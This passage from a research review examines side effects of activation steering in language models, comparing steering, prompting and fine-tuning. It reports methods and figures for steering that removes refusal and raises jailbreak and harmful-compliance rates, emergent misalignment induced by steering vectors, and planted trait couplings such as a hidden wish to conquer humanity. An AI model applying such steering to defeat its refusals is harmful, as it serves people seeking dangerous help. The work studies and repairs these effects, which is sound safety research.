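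There is little direct evidence on whether steering toward a harmless goal weakens refusal of harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé tested their vectors for reducing unfaithful answers on distracting texts, not harmful requests, and none of the three studies steered against social bias. Running jailbreaks on SteeringSafety's steered models, at the settings its search already chose, would show whether steering had little effect on refusal or the requests were too easy to refuse.

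## Do prompting and fine-tuning cause fewer side effects?

SteeringSafety compares five steering methods with one another and with the unsteered model, but it doesn't test prompting or fine-tuning, so it can't show whether either would cause fewer side effects. Other studies cover parts of the question, and one, by Yang and colleagues, scores steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same tests. The evidence mostly favors prompting, but in some experiments the prompts also changed the target behavior less, which makes side effects easier to avoid.

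### Side effects of prompts

A prompt can cause changes that the user didn't request. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking models to rewrite texts. It scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, using fixed formulas instead of an LLM judge. The four scores place each text at a point in a four-dimensional space, and each request specifies the point the rewrite should reach.

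Let z₀ be the position of the original text, z* the requested position and ẑ the position of the model's output. The steering error is the distance between z* and ẑ, and it has two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested move. Orthogonality is the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the length of the move the model made. Orthogonality is 0 if the text moved only along the requested line and 1 if it moved only at right angles to it.

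Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and a user wants the difficulty raised to 0.7 with nothing else changed. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. The difficulty is 0.1 short of the target, and the requested change was 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Formality also rose by 0.3, and the total change has length √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71.

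The Llama model with the fewest side effects, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median orthogonality of 0.72 over 2,048 requests, about the same as in the example. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but their orthogonality was nearly as high as that of smaller ones. Some of this orthogonality isn't a side effect in the usual sense, because each request named three of the four attributes, and changing those three in the wrong proportions would also give a score above zero. But Chang and colleagues saw side effects with simpler requests too. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B only for harder text, it also made the text more formal.

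Telling the models not to change anything else didn't solve the problem, but generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the smallest steering error helped. With four tries, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median orthogonality of 0.67, so it could produce better rewrites but rarely did. Each doubling of the number of tries lowered the median steering error by at most 0.03, and the method works only if the developer can score the side effects automatically.

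Cho and colleagues studied side effects on tone instead of measurable text features. They told GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B to adopt one of 12 styles, and an LLM judge compared each reply with one written without the instruction. If the instruction has no effect on a quality, the styled reply should win half the time. Replies told to be concise won only 26% of the comparisons on expertise and 23% on helpfulness. As in the matrix of 67 steered behaviors, two qualities could affect each other in opposite ways. Asking for expertise made replies seem more efficient (a 66% win rate), while asking for efficiency made them seem less expert (35%). The effects also varied by model, and GPT-5-mini's were weak in task-oriented conversations.

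*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for prompts that assign the model an expert role. These prompts made answers deeper but less clear and direct, and the two changes partly canceled out in a single overall score.

These side effects are all stylistic. They show that prompting for one trait can change others, but they don't show whether asking for a concise answer makes a model more sycophantic or easier to jailbreak.

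### Steering compared with prompting

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B toward 50 behaviors and compared it with the same model prompted to act out each one. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each reply showed the behavior on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviors, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
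| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked for some rules of style and format, a fifth category, but not for others. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to impersonate someone.

Bas and Novak didn't measure any untargeted behaviors. Their only evidence on side effects is ratings of coherence and relevance to the question. Steered replies averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, while prompted replies averaged about 88 for coherence and 79 or 82 for relevance, depending on the model. These averages may exaggerate the damage from a well-tuned vector because they cover all trials, including those with coefficients of up to 20, at which coherence fell almost to zero. They also combine all the categories. A comparison limited to personality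 traits and misalignment behaviors would be more useful, because steering and prompting were about equally successful in those categories. Bas and Novak list fine-tuning as a third method but report no results for it.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering reduces general ability. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that picks sparse autoencoder features to match a description of the wanted behavior. They had two Llama models answer 171 MMLU questions while showing one of 14 behaviors, such as being funny, empathetic or concise. An LLM judge rated how well each answer showed the behavior, on a scale up to 5.

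| | Llama-3.1-8B: behavior | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Llama-3.3-70B: behavior | Llama-3.3-70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.78 | 64% | 3.09 | 86% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 66% | 3.11 | 87% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46% | 3.57 | 73% |
| Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.86 | 53% | 3.33 | 79% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting has the best overall balance. It did not reduce accuracy, but on the larger model it raised the behavior score by only 0.02 points, compared with 0.48 for steering. They also argue that the steering mechanism, not the requested behaviors, caused the loss of accuracy, because prompts asking for the same behaviors did not reduce it. To support that argument, the prompts would need to have produced the behaviors about as strongly as steering did.

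The last row is better evidence against Auto Steer. On the smaller model, adding a prompt to the steering produced stronger behavior and higher accuracy than steering alone, so at least some of the lost accuracy wasn't necessary to produce the behavior.

Cho and colleagues also compared prompting with steering directly. After finding that some style instructions suppressed another quality, they tried to restore that quality by either naming it in the prompt or adding a CAA vector for it. With Llama-3 told to be concise, the second instruction raised the win rate for expertise from 28% to 71%, and the vector raised it to 66%. But the win rate for concision fell from 81% to 48% with the instruction and to 37% with the vector. In all five pairs of styles they tested, the instruction restored the lost quality a little better than the vector did, and in four it also preserved more of the original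 style. Many of the differences were only a few points, but since prompting usually did better on both counts, its smaller side effects can't be explained by a weaker effect on the quality being restored.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets developers penalize side effects directly, if they can measure them. Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn a higher reward, and they gave higher rewards for lower steering error. They used a simpler version of the rewriting task, in which the only attributes were reading difficulty and formality, and each request named one of them. The table gives average scores, where lower is better.

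| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 answers, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Before training, the model had few side effects partly because it changed so little. It copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, which gives a perfect score for orthogonality, the share of the total movement that was not requested. Training on the full error ended the copying and brought the model much closer to the requested changes, while orthogonality stayed about the same. Since the texts now moved further, the unrequested changes probably grew in absolute terms, but no faster than the intended ones. This is a better result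 than the researchers' summary that side effects remain. Leaving side effects out of the reward more than doubled orthogonality.

Chang and colleagues also report that training made the two attributes easier to control separately. The gap in orthogonality scores (lower is better) between requests to move the attributes in opposite directions and requests to move them together nearly vanished, but mainly because scores for moving them together got worse, from 0.216 to 0.322. Scores for moving them in opposite directions hardly improved, from 0.330 to 0.317.

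Most fine-tuning has no such penalty, and its side effects can be broad. Earlier research found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave harmfully on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou et al., 2026) tested whether a steering vector can cause the same effect.

They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests. Each layer's steering vector was the average difference between the two models' activations at that layer. They multiplied the vectors by 3 and added them to the original model's activations at layers 22 to 25 while it read the prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its reply. They repeated the procedure on five other models, using different layers. This table gives the percentage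 of harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark that got a reply both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 13 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 20 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 22 | 58 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 1 | 20 |

The steered models did worse than the fine-tuned ones in all six cases and again on a second benchmark. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code caused no comparable harm, so the content of the training data mattered.

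Whether steering looks safer or more dangerous than fine-tuning depends heavily on the steering strength, though. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful replies to 20% of requests. Steering with a multiplier of 1, which adds just the average shift that fine-tuning caused at those layers, gave a rate of only 0.3%. At 2.5 the rate was 37%, and at 5 it was zero because the model wrote nonsense. Cao and colleagues report two different rates for a multiplier of 3, 23% in the main comparison and 13% in the experiment that varied the strength.

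Their main results also don't show whether the steered models write insecure code as often as the fine-tuned ones, so the two interventions may not be equally successful on the narrow task. The benchmarks measure compliance with harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment usually means harmful answers to innocent, open-ended questions, so the findings are closer to the loss of refusal in the studies of harmless steering goals.

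Fine-tuning did cause one side effect that steering mostly avoided. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B put unrelated code into many of its harmful answers to StrongREJECT. A judge rated this from 0 to 100, and the average was 40 for the fine-tuned model and 11 for the steered one. Cao and colleagues point out that the steered model's cleaner answers would be more useful to someone with bad intentions.

### All three on the same tests

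In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues tested 19 steering methods, two ways of prompting and two ways of fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Full fine-tuning updates the model's existing weights, while LoRA keeps them fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Each method had to make the model work a given concept into every reply, whatever the question. The tests covered 500 concepts, but full fine-tuning took so much compute that it was tested on only 20.

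Five of the eleven side-effect tests concern safety and reliability, and the others cover fluency, relevance to the question, following instructions, and general ability.

No steering method on either model expressed the concepts more strongly than the better prompting method without also causing larger side effects on average. A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts its strength at each token, expressed the concepts more strongly on the 9-billion-parameter model, but its eleven side-effect scores worsened by an average of 12% of their range.

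For English questions to the smaller model, Yang and colleagues also give separate figures for relevance and fluency. All three columns use scales from 0 to 2. The better prompting method uses an instruction that another language model writes for each concept, while the simple one uses a fixed sentence.

| Method | Type | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
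| Written instruction | Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed sentence | Prompting | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | Fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR | Steering, trained | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| FLAS | Steering, trained | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| RePS | Steering, trained | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| HyperSteer | Steering, trained | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
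| DiffMean | Steering, difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Comparisons are fairer between methods with about the same success on the target. In three such pairs, steering had larger side effects than prompting or fine-tuning. RePS expressed the concepts nearly as strongly as the written instruction but lost four times as much relevance. FLAS matched LoRA but lost about twice as much relevance. HyperSteer matched the fixed sentence and lost only slightly more relevance, but much more fluency. The two prompting methods also differ a lot from each other, so a result for "prompting" depends on who wrote the prompt.

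LoRA expressed the concepts a little more strongly than the written instruction did, but lost nearly three times as much relevance. LoRA might look better or worse at another strength. Yang and colleagues tested prompting and fine-tuning at only one setting each, but tested most steering methods at 14.

DiffMean is the method most similar to those in SteeringSafety, all five of which compute a direction without training one. Yang and colleagues found that methods of this kind generally had worse trade-offs than trained ones. Their comparison put these methods at a disadvantage because it fixed the steering layer at 20 for both models, whereas SteeringSafety searches for a good layer. Better tuning might reduce the difference.

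Results in other languages were usually worse. On Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish questions, the loss of relevance rose from 0.11 to 0.20 for the written instruction, from 0.30 to 0.47 for LoRA and from 0.27 to 0.61 for DiffMean.

The ranking is less certain for safety behaviors. The overall score averages all eleven tests, so Yang and colleagues recomputed it with a million random sets of weights. When the weights were fairly even, another method almost never beat the written instruction on both success and side effects. When most of the weight fell on a few tests, some method did so in 11% of draws on the smaller model and 8% on the larger one. Some side effects must therefore be smaller with another method. Over-refusal may be one of them, because the methods' ranking on that test had little or no relation to their ranking on most others. SteerScope also doesn't test sycophancy, moral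 judgment or political leaning, and it apparently sends its harmful requests without a jailbreak.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Above all, a comparison should use methods that are equally successful on the target behavior. Steering makes this easy, because a developer can raise the coefficient until the steered model matches the prompted one. Prompts and fine-tuning also need to be tested at a range of strengths. Chang and colleagues varied their prompts with words such as "slightly" and "much", and a developer could vary fine-tuning by training for longer or by scaling the change in the weights.

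The methods should also get the same examples, a similar amount of tuning, and the same rule for choosing settings. The untargeted tests should include jailbreaks for all three methods, and the results should list each behavior separately.

For some targets, the methods can't be equally successful. Bas and Novak couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B into a convincing Marie Curie, and a plain instruction to stop refusing probably wouldn't get a chat model to answer harmful requests as often as DIM does. In such cases, we would learn little about which method is more precise by comparing side effects, because only one method achieves the target behavior.

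## Why does steering one behavior change another, and can it be prevented?

The remedy for a side effect depends on its cause. If the directions for two behaviors overlap, a developer could remove the overlap. If a steering direction contains more than the intended behavior, a direction that isolates that behavior would help. But if a model learned in training to link two behaviors, editing the direction may change little. Researchers have proposed all three explanations, and their attempts to reduce side effects provide some of the best evidence about them.

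### Features that share dimensions

A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for at most 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions. A language model probably represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, which requires their directions to overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this arrangement, called superposition, in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

If a concept has direction f, the dot product f · v measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation v. Steering with direction d* and coefficient α changes that value by α(f · d*), which is zero only if f and d* are perpendicular. For example, a model with two dimensions might represent three concepts with directions 120° apart. The dot product of any two is then −0.5, so raising one concept by 2 lowers each of the others by 1.

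Siu and colleagues consider superposition the simplest explanation that fits their results, but they offer it only as a hypothesis. Side effects in SteeringSafety depend on the combination of method, model and target, as one would expect if each model arranges its concepts differently. To confirm the hypothesis, they would have to identify the overlapping concepts behind a particular side effect and show that the steering direction acts on them, which they say activation measurements cannot yet support.

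The superposition hypothesis is also hard to refute, because some arrangement of concepts could produce almost any pattern of side effects. A simple version predicts that behaviors with more similar steering directions affect each other more. The measurements of 67 behaviors mostly contradict this, since cosine similarity explained little of the side effects and some pairs of behaviors affected each other in opposite ways. Superposition could still be right, however, because a steering direction is only an estimate of where a concept lies, and later layers transform the activations further.

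### Directions that carry more than the behavior

A steering direction includes every systematic difference between the two sets of contrastive prompts, so steering along it may also change behaviors that happened to vary with the target behavior in those prompts. Siu and colleagues suggest that their five methods may differ simply in how much of this unrelated variation they capture.

If side effects come from the steering direction rather than from links between behaviors in the model, two directions computed differently for the same target should have different side effects. One result in SteeringSafety fits this. CAA and PCA both reduced extrinsic hallucination on Llama-3.1-8B, but PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination while CAA made it worse. If the model tied the two kinds of hallucination together, both methods should have moved intrinsic hallucination the same way. The comparison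 isn't clean, though, because the two methods also steered at different layers and tokens.

Siu and colleagues also guess that differences of means work best for behaviors with a sharp boundary, such as refusal, while PCA and LAT might capture more diffuse behaviors, such as hallucination, while also picking up more unrelated variation. They argue that if any single explanation were correct, the methods would rank the same for every target, but the rankings differ. This argument is weak because their guesses about sharp and diffuse behaviors already predict that the ranking should depend on the target.

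### Behaviors linked in training

*Behavioral Couplings* shows that training can link two unrelated behaviors. The researchers invented three characters, each with two unusual behaviors. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. For each character, they generated 1,000 documents in styles such as encyclopedia entries and news articles, mixed them with ordinary web text, and trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B to predict the text. Afterwards, the model showed each behavior in at most a few answers.

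They then computed a steering direction for one of the two behaviors, added it to the model's activations, and measured the other behavior. They tried many layers and coefficients, and these are the highest rates they found. The last column gives the rates after they removed the untargeted behavior's direction from the steering direction.

| Steered behavior | Untargeted behavior | Highest rate | Highest rate, overlap removed |
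|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

The same steering didn't bring out the untargeted behaviors in a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, so the steering directions can't have been the whole cause. Prompts that asked for only the first behavior also brought out the second in 45% to 56% of answers, but only in the model trained on the documents.

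The rates are rough estimates. Each behavior had ten test questions, and the steered model apparently answered each one once, so 60% probably means six of the ten answers. The highest rate over many settings also overstates the effect of a typical setting, and the untargeted behaviors appeared only in limited ranges of layers and coefficients.

Steering one behavior may change another because the model learned about a character from the documents, and strengthening one of the character's behaviors leads the model to act like the character in general. Fine-tuning experiments support this explanation. Training the model on question-and-answer pairs that showed only a preference for owls brought out a preference for acacia trees in 49% to 93% of answers. Training it to prefer cats or eagles instead did so in at most 9%.

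Links between behaviors could also form chains. The researchers added documents about a new character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After they fine-tuned the model to explain science like a rubber duck, it recommended whisky in 64% of answers. No document mentioned both behaviors, so a developer could not have found the link by searching the training data for them together.

It is unknown how often ordinary training creates such links. The documents were unusually explicit. Their writers were instructed to state, for example, that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. Ordinary web text rarely describes two traits so consistently. But warmth and flattery often appear together in people, and earlier research found that fine-tuning models to be warmer also makes them more sycophantic, which could be a naturally occurring example of such a link.

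### Making directions perpendicular

If overlap between directions causes side effects, removing the overlap should stop them. Let v be the steering direction and u the direction for the behavior to protect, scaled to length one. The corrected direction is

v⊥ = v − (v · u) u

This applies DIM's formula for activations to the steering direction instead. For example, if v is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which is perpendicular to u.

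*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a case in which stopping a model from giving in to unsupported objections may also stop it from changing its answer when the user has good evidence. To separate the two behaviors, the researchers removed the direction for justified changes of mind from the direction for giving in, though they call the test preliminary and ran it only on TruthfulQA.

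This correction, called orthogonalization, has mostly had disappointing results. In *Behavioral Couplings*, it left the untargeted behaviors nearly as common as before. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tried it on directions for personality traits. Even when they made the directions exactly perpendicular, steering one trait changed others, and the steering sometimes became weaker. They conclude that the traits occupy a "slightly coupled subspace", which limits how independently anyone can control them.

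In the example above, the corrected direction has length 4 instead of 5, which suggests why steering can become weaker. If the removed part produced much of the effect, scaling the direction back to length 5 won't restore it. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) also reports that making trait directions strictly orthogonal substantially weakens steering. It suggests that removing what the traits share pushes the directions outside the model's usual range of activations.

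Steering directions can also interfere when they are nearly perpendicular from the start. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) used five directions, for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. No two had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet steering along them changed the same general tendency to act independently. This resembles the elaboration axis among the 67 behaviors, where many different steering directions made the text longer or shorter.

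Steering one behavior can also have little effect on another even when their directions overlap substantially. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, but steering toward nervousness changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. If side effects were proportional to overlap, we would expect a figure closer to 60%.

Steering at a different layer doesn't avoid interference between behaviors. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the directions for the same pair of attributes could be almost perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. The choice of layer therefore determines which kind of interference occurs.

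Orthogonalization is more useful for steering toward two behaviors at once. If the two directions overlap, adding both pushes the model too far along the shared part, or the pushes partly cancel. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that making the directions perpendicular solves this problem and stops the result from depending on which behavior comes first. But a side effect on a behavior that nobody is steering depends on what the rest of the model does with the altered activations, which orthogonalization at one layer can't control.

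### Steering fewer prompts and fewer tokens

Conditional steering keeps the same steering direction but applies it only to some prompts. SteeringSafety adapts a method called conditional activation steering, which computes a second vector, the condition vector, from calibration prompts. For each new prompt, the system calculates the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and the condition vector, and it steers the reply only if the similarity is above a threshold learned in advance.

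With a similarity threshold of 0.3, conditional steering would apply to a request for a bomb recipe with a similarity of 0.5 but not to a request for a bread recipe with a similarity of 0.1. Steering might well have changed the answer about bread if it had been applied. Conditional steering can therefore reduce measured side effects without separating any behaviors inside the model.

Siu and colleagues compared standard steering, which uses a KL filter, with steering without the filter and conditional steering, also without the filter. Dropping the filter made steering more effective against refusal and hallucination but often more than doubled entanglement, so the strongest settings apparently also disturb the most other behaviors. For refusal, conditional steering was about as effective as steering without the filter, while entanglement stayed near the standard level. For hallucination,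 conditional steering was usually the most effective of the three and added only a little entanglement. With DIM, for example, it reduced Gemma-2-2B's hallucinations by 54.5% on self-contradictory texts, where the model should point out the conflict.

Conditional steering did worse on bias. Its condition vector has to distinguish bias questions from ordinary Alpaca instructions, and Siu and colleagues explain that the two are so similar that the system steers too often. Harmful requests are easier to recognize than multiple-choice questions that might invite a stereotype.

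Conditional steering also failed when Siu and colleagues used it to steer Llama-3.1-8B against intrinsic hallucination. The model became partially jailbroken, far more explicitly biased and less moral. Since the model runs normally whenever the similarity is below the threshold, those changes must come from prompts that exceeded it, including harmful requests. Better calibration might fix this, but it would need examples of prompts that should not trigger steering.

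The comparison doesn't show how much the condition alone contributes, because the conditional setting also drops the KL filter. A fourth setting, with both the filter and the condition, would help separate their effects. All the averages include CAA, PCA and LAT, which barely changed refusal when the filter was on.

An attacker could also exploit a system that reduces refusals of harmless questions by steering only when a question looks harmless. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks make harmful requests look more like harmless ones in the activations, so such a system might steer on jailbroken requests too.

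Another approach is to steer fewer tokens. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors that they add to only a few prompt tokens, and never to the tokens the model generates. The edit still influences the reply because the model stores information about the prompt and uses it to generate each new token. They trained the steering coefficient together with the direction, so they didn't have to search for a good coefficient afterwards. These vectors were better than vectors applied to the whole text at working a concept into replies, and gave a better balance between general ability and resistance to attacks. Siu and colleagues had guessed that steering fewer tokens would reduce entanglement but weaken the effect on the target behavior. Bao and colleagues' results suggest that trained vectors can avoid this weakening, at least for expressing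 a concept.

### Removing the part that weakens refusal

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried to repair steering vectors that make models easier to jailbreak. They searched for whatever direction would work best, instead of making the obvious repair of removing the refusal direction from the vector with the formula for v⊥. They call their method CAST, an abbreviation also used for conditional activation steering, which has little in common with it.

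The method learns a unit-length direction r and removes it from the steering vector. With a good r, the steered model should refuse harmful prompts as often as the unsteered model does, and harmless prompts no more often. Its replies to prompts related to the target behavior should stay close to those produced with the original vector.

To measure refusal, Li and Kasneci use the KL divergence formula but sum only over words that often begin a refusal, such as "I" and "cannot". The training lowers the loss of refusal on harmful prompts and treats the other two requirements as limits. Each limit has a weight that rises while the vector violates the limit and falls once the vector meets it, so the weights don't have to be set by hand.

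They tested three models on vectors for three behaviors: accepting correction by humans, seeking power, and being aware of itself as an AI. They chose these because they were the easiest to steer. The models received harmful requests in seven forms: plain, inside three fixed jailbreak templates, and rewritten by three automated attacks that the training had not included. These are the average attack success rates, in percent:

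| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original steering vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the refusal direction recovered less than half of the lost safety on the 14-billion-parameter model and very little on the other two. Removing the learned direction restored nearly all of it, or more than was lost. This repair also worked against the automated attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B, at a coefficient of 1.5, the original vectors raised the success rate of the AutoDAN attack by 47.7 points, and the repaired vectors raised it by 1.4. Across all models, attacks and coefficients, the repaired vectors never raised attack success by more than 4.6 points.

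The repair largely preserved the target effect on two of the models. An LLM judge rated how strongly replies showed each behavior, and the repaired vectors produced on average 105% of the original change on Qwen2.5-7B and 113% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen2.5-14B, the average was 88%, and it fell to about 75% when the vectors steered toward the behavior instead of away from it. The original vectors had also damaged safety most on this model, so some of what weakened refusal may also have produced the intended behavior.

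The repair had a smaller drawback on harmless questions that look harmful. The original vectors had lowered Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on these questions by up to 5.6 points, and the repair undid much of this improvement. False refusals of ordinary instructions hardly changed.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful and useful parts of a steering vector are largely separable, which supports the idea that directions carry more than the intended behavior. But when they trained without the limits, the two parts looked less separate. The table shows how the vector for accepting correction changes Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the unsteered model. Behavior is scored from 0 to 10, and the other two columns are in percentage points.

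| Version of the vector | Attack success | Behavior | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Repaired, with both limits | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| Without the limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| Without the limit on changes to the target | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Without either | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without limits, the training stopped harmful replies the easy way, by making the model refuse about half of the harmless questions too.

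The repair may also add effects that the original vector didn't have. If the steering vector is (2, 0) and r points along (1, 1), removing r leaves (1, −1). The repaired vector now lowers the second number, which the original left unchanged. A successful repair therefore doesn't prove that the harmful part was in the original vector. On both Qwen models, attack success fell below its unsteered level, so the repaired vectors did more than undo the damage. The training encourages this because its measure of lost refusal keeps improving when the model refuses more than it did before steering. By SteeringSafety's definition, the extra resistance is also a side effect, although a beneficial one.

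The main experiments measure only one kind of side effect. To protect moral judgment or political leaning in the same way, a developer would need a suitable measure and training prompts for each, and would have to know in advance that the behavior needed protection. The method in *Behavioral Couplings* also requires knowing which behavior to remove. Its researchers trained the model to stop showing the untargeted behavior, and later fine-tuning on the other behavior no longer brought it out in any of the three cases. They didn't report whether this also worked against steering.

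### Choosing the least disruptive change

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents COAST, a method meant to reduce side effects without specifying them in advance. Many altered activations can align equally well with a target direction, and COAST chooses the one that should disturb everything else least.

Let h be the original activation and x the altered one, both scaled to length one. COAST fixes how closely x must align with the target direction d, and then minimizes

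(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ sets the penalty for moving in each direction. Nguyen and colleagues estimate it from the model's activations on a sample of text, so the penalty is larger along directions that the activations use heavily. If the penalty were the same in every direction, the best choice would be to rotate h straight toward d until it reached the required alignment, a method called Slerp.

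In an invented example with three numbers, the target direction is (1, 0, 0) and the first number must reach 0.6. A change in the second number is penalized nine times as heavily as the same change in the third.

| | Activation | Cost of changing the second and third numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (0, 0.60, 0.80) | |
| Slerp | (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.155 |
| COAST | (0.60, 0.57, 0.56) | 0.065 |

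Slerp shrinks both numbers in proportion. COAST leaves the expensive one almost unchanged and takes more from the cheap one.

The researchers steered four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to stop refusing harmful requests. They measured side effects with six 100-question tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. At the same attack success rate, COAST kept accuracy up to 20 points higher than plain addition. It also raised attack success by up to 30 points more than Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane.

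Slerp did almost as well, however. These figures are averages over steering strengths, in percent:

| Model | Attack success, Slerp | Attack success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |

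Accuracy differed by at most a third of a point. Both methods keep the activation's length constant, and this probably explains most of the advantage over plain addition, rather than the matrix Σ. On Qwen2.5-14B, COAST was slightly worse at changing the target behavior, and neither method removed much refusal. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST falls behind where its step-by-step search misses the best answer, and that a finer search could fix this.

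They also report that their cost formula predicts the damage, because its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on all six tests with Qwen2.5-14B. But each data point is a method at a particular strength, and stronger steering both raises the formula's value and lowers accuracy. Almost any measure that grows with steering strength would therefore correlate similarly with accuracy. A better test would compare different directions at equal strength.

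Five of COAST's six tests measure general ability, and the sixth is TruthfulQA. In SteeringSafety, reasoning was the most robust group of behaviors, with an entanglement score below 0.02 whatever the target, while social behaviors and normative judgment changed most. The tests therefore show that COAST preserves the abilities that steering damages least. The matrix Σ gives no special weight to sycophancy or moral judgment, and a small movement along a direction that rarely matters in general text could still change either one. The formula lets developers give particular concepts more weight, but they would first need to know the concepts' directions, which again requires measuring them.

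## How far can the scores be trusted?

An entanglement score combines changes on many separate tests, each with its own errors. In SteeringSafety, the errors are largest for social behaviors such as sycophancy, which changed more than any other group. The benchmark measures them with some of its smallest samples and its least reliable judge.

### Sampling error

Siu and colleagues measure social behaviors with DarkBench, a set of prompts that invite a chatbot to manipulate its user. Each DarkBench test has 109 or 110 prompts. If a model's true score is p, a score from n prompts has a standard error of

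√( p(1 − p) / n )

If the true score is 50% and the benchmark has 110 items, the standard error is 4.8 points, so the measured score will usually fall within 9 points of the true one.

Comparing a model before and after steering is more precise, because both versions answer the same prompts and always choose the most likely next token. Only prompts where the verdict flips affect the difference. If a share f of the n verdicts flips, and flips are equally likely in both directions, the standard error of the change is √(f/n). With 110 prompts and a tenth of the verdicts flipping, the standard error is √(0.1/110), or 0.030, so a change of up to 6 points could easily be chance.

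Entanglement doesn't average this noise away, because it squares the changes first. Suppose steering rewords many replies but leaves the model's true rate of sycophancy and of every other behavior the same. One measured score might rise by 3 points and another fall by 3. The average change is zero, but the root mean square is 3 points. In general, the expected value of a squared change is

(true change)² + (standard error)²

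so noise always adds to the score. Entanglement would be exactly zero only if, on every test, the flips in one direction exactly balanced the flips in the other.

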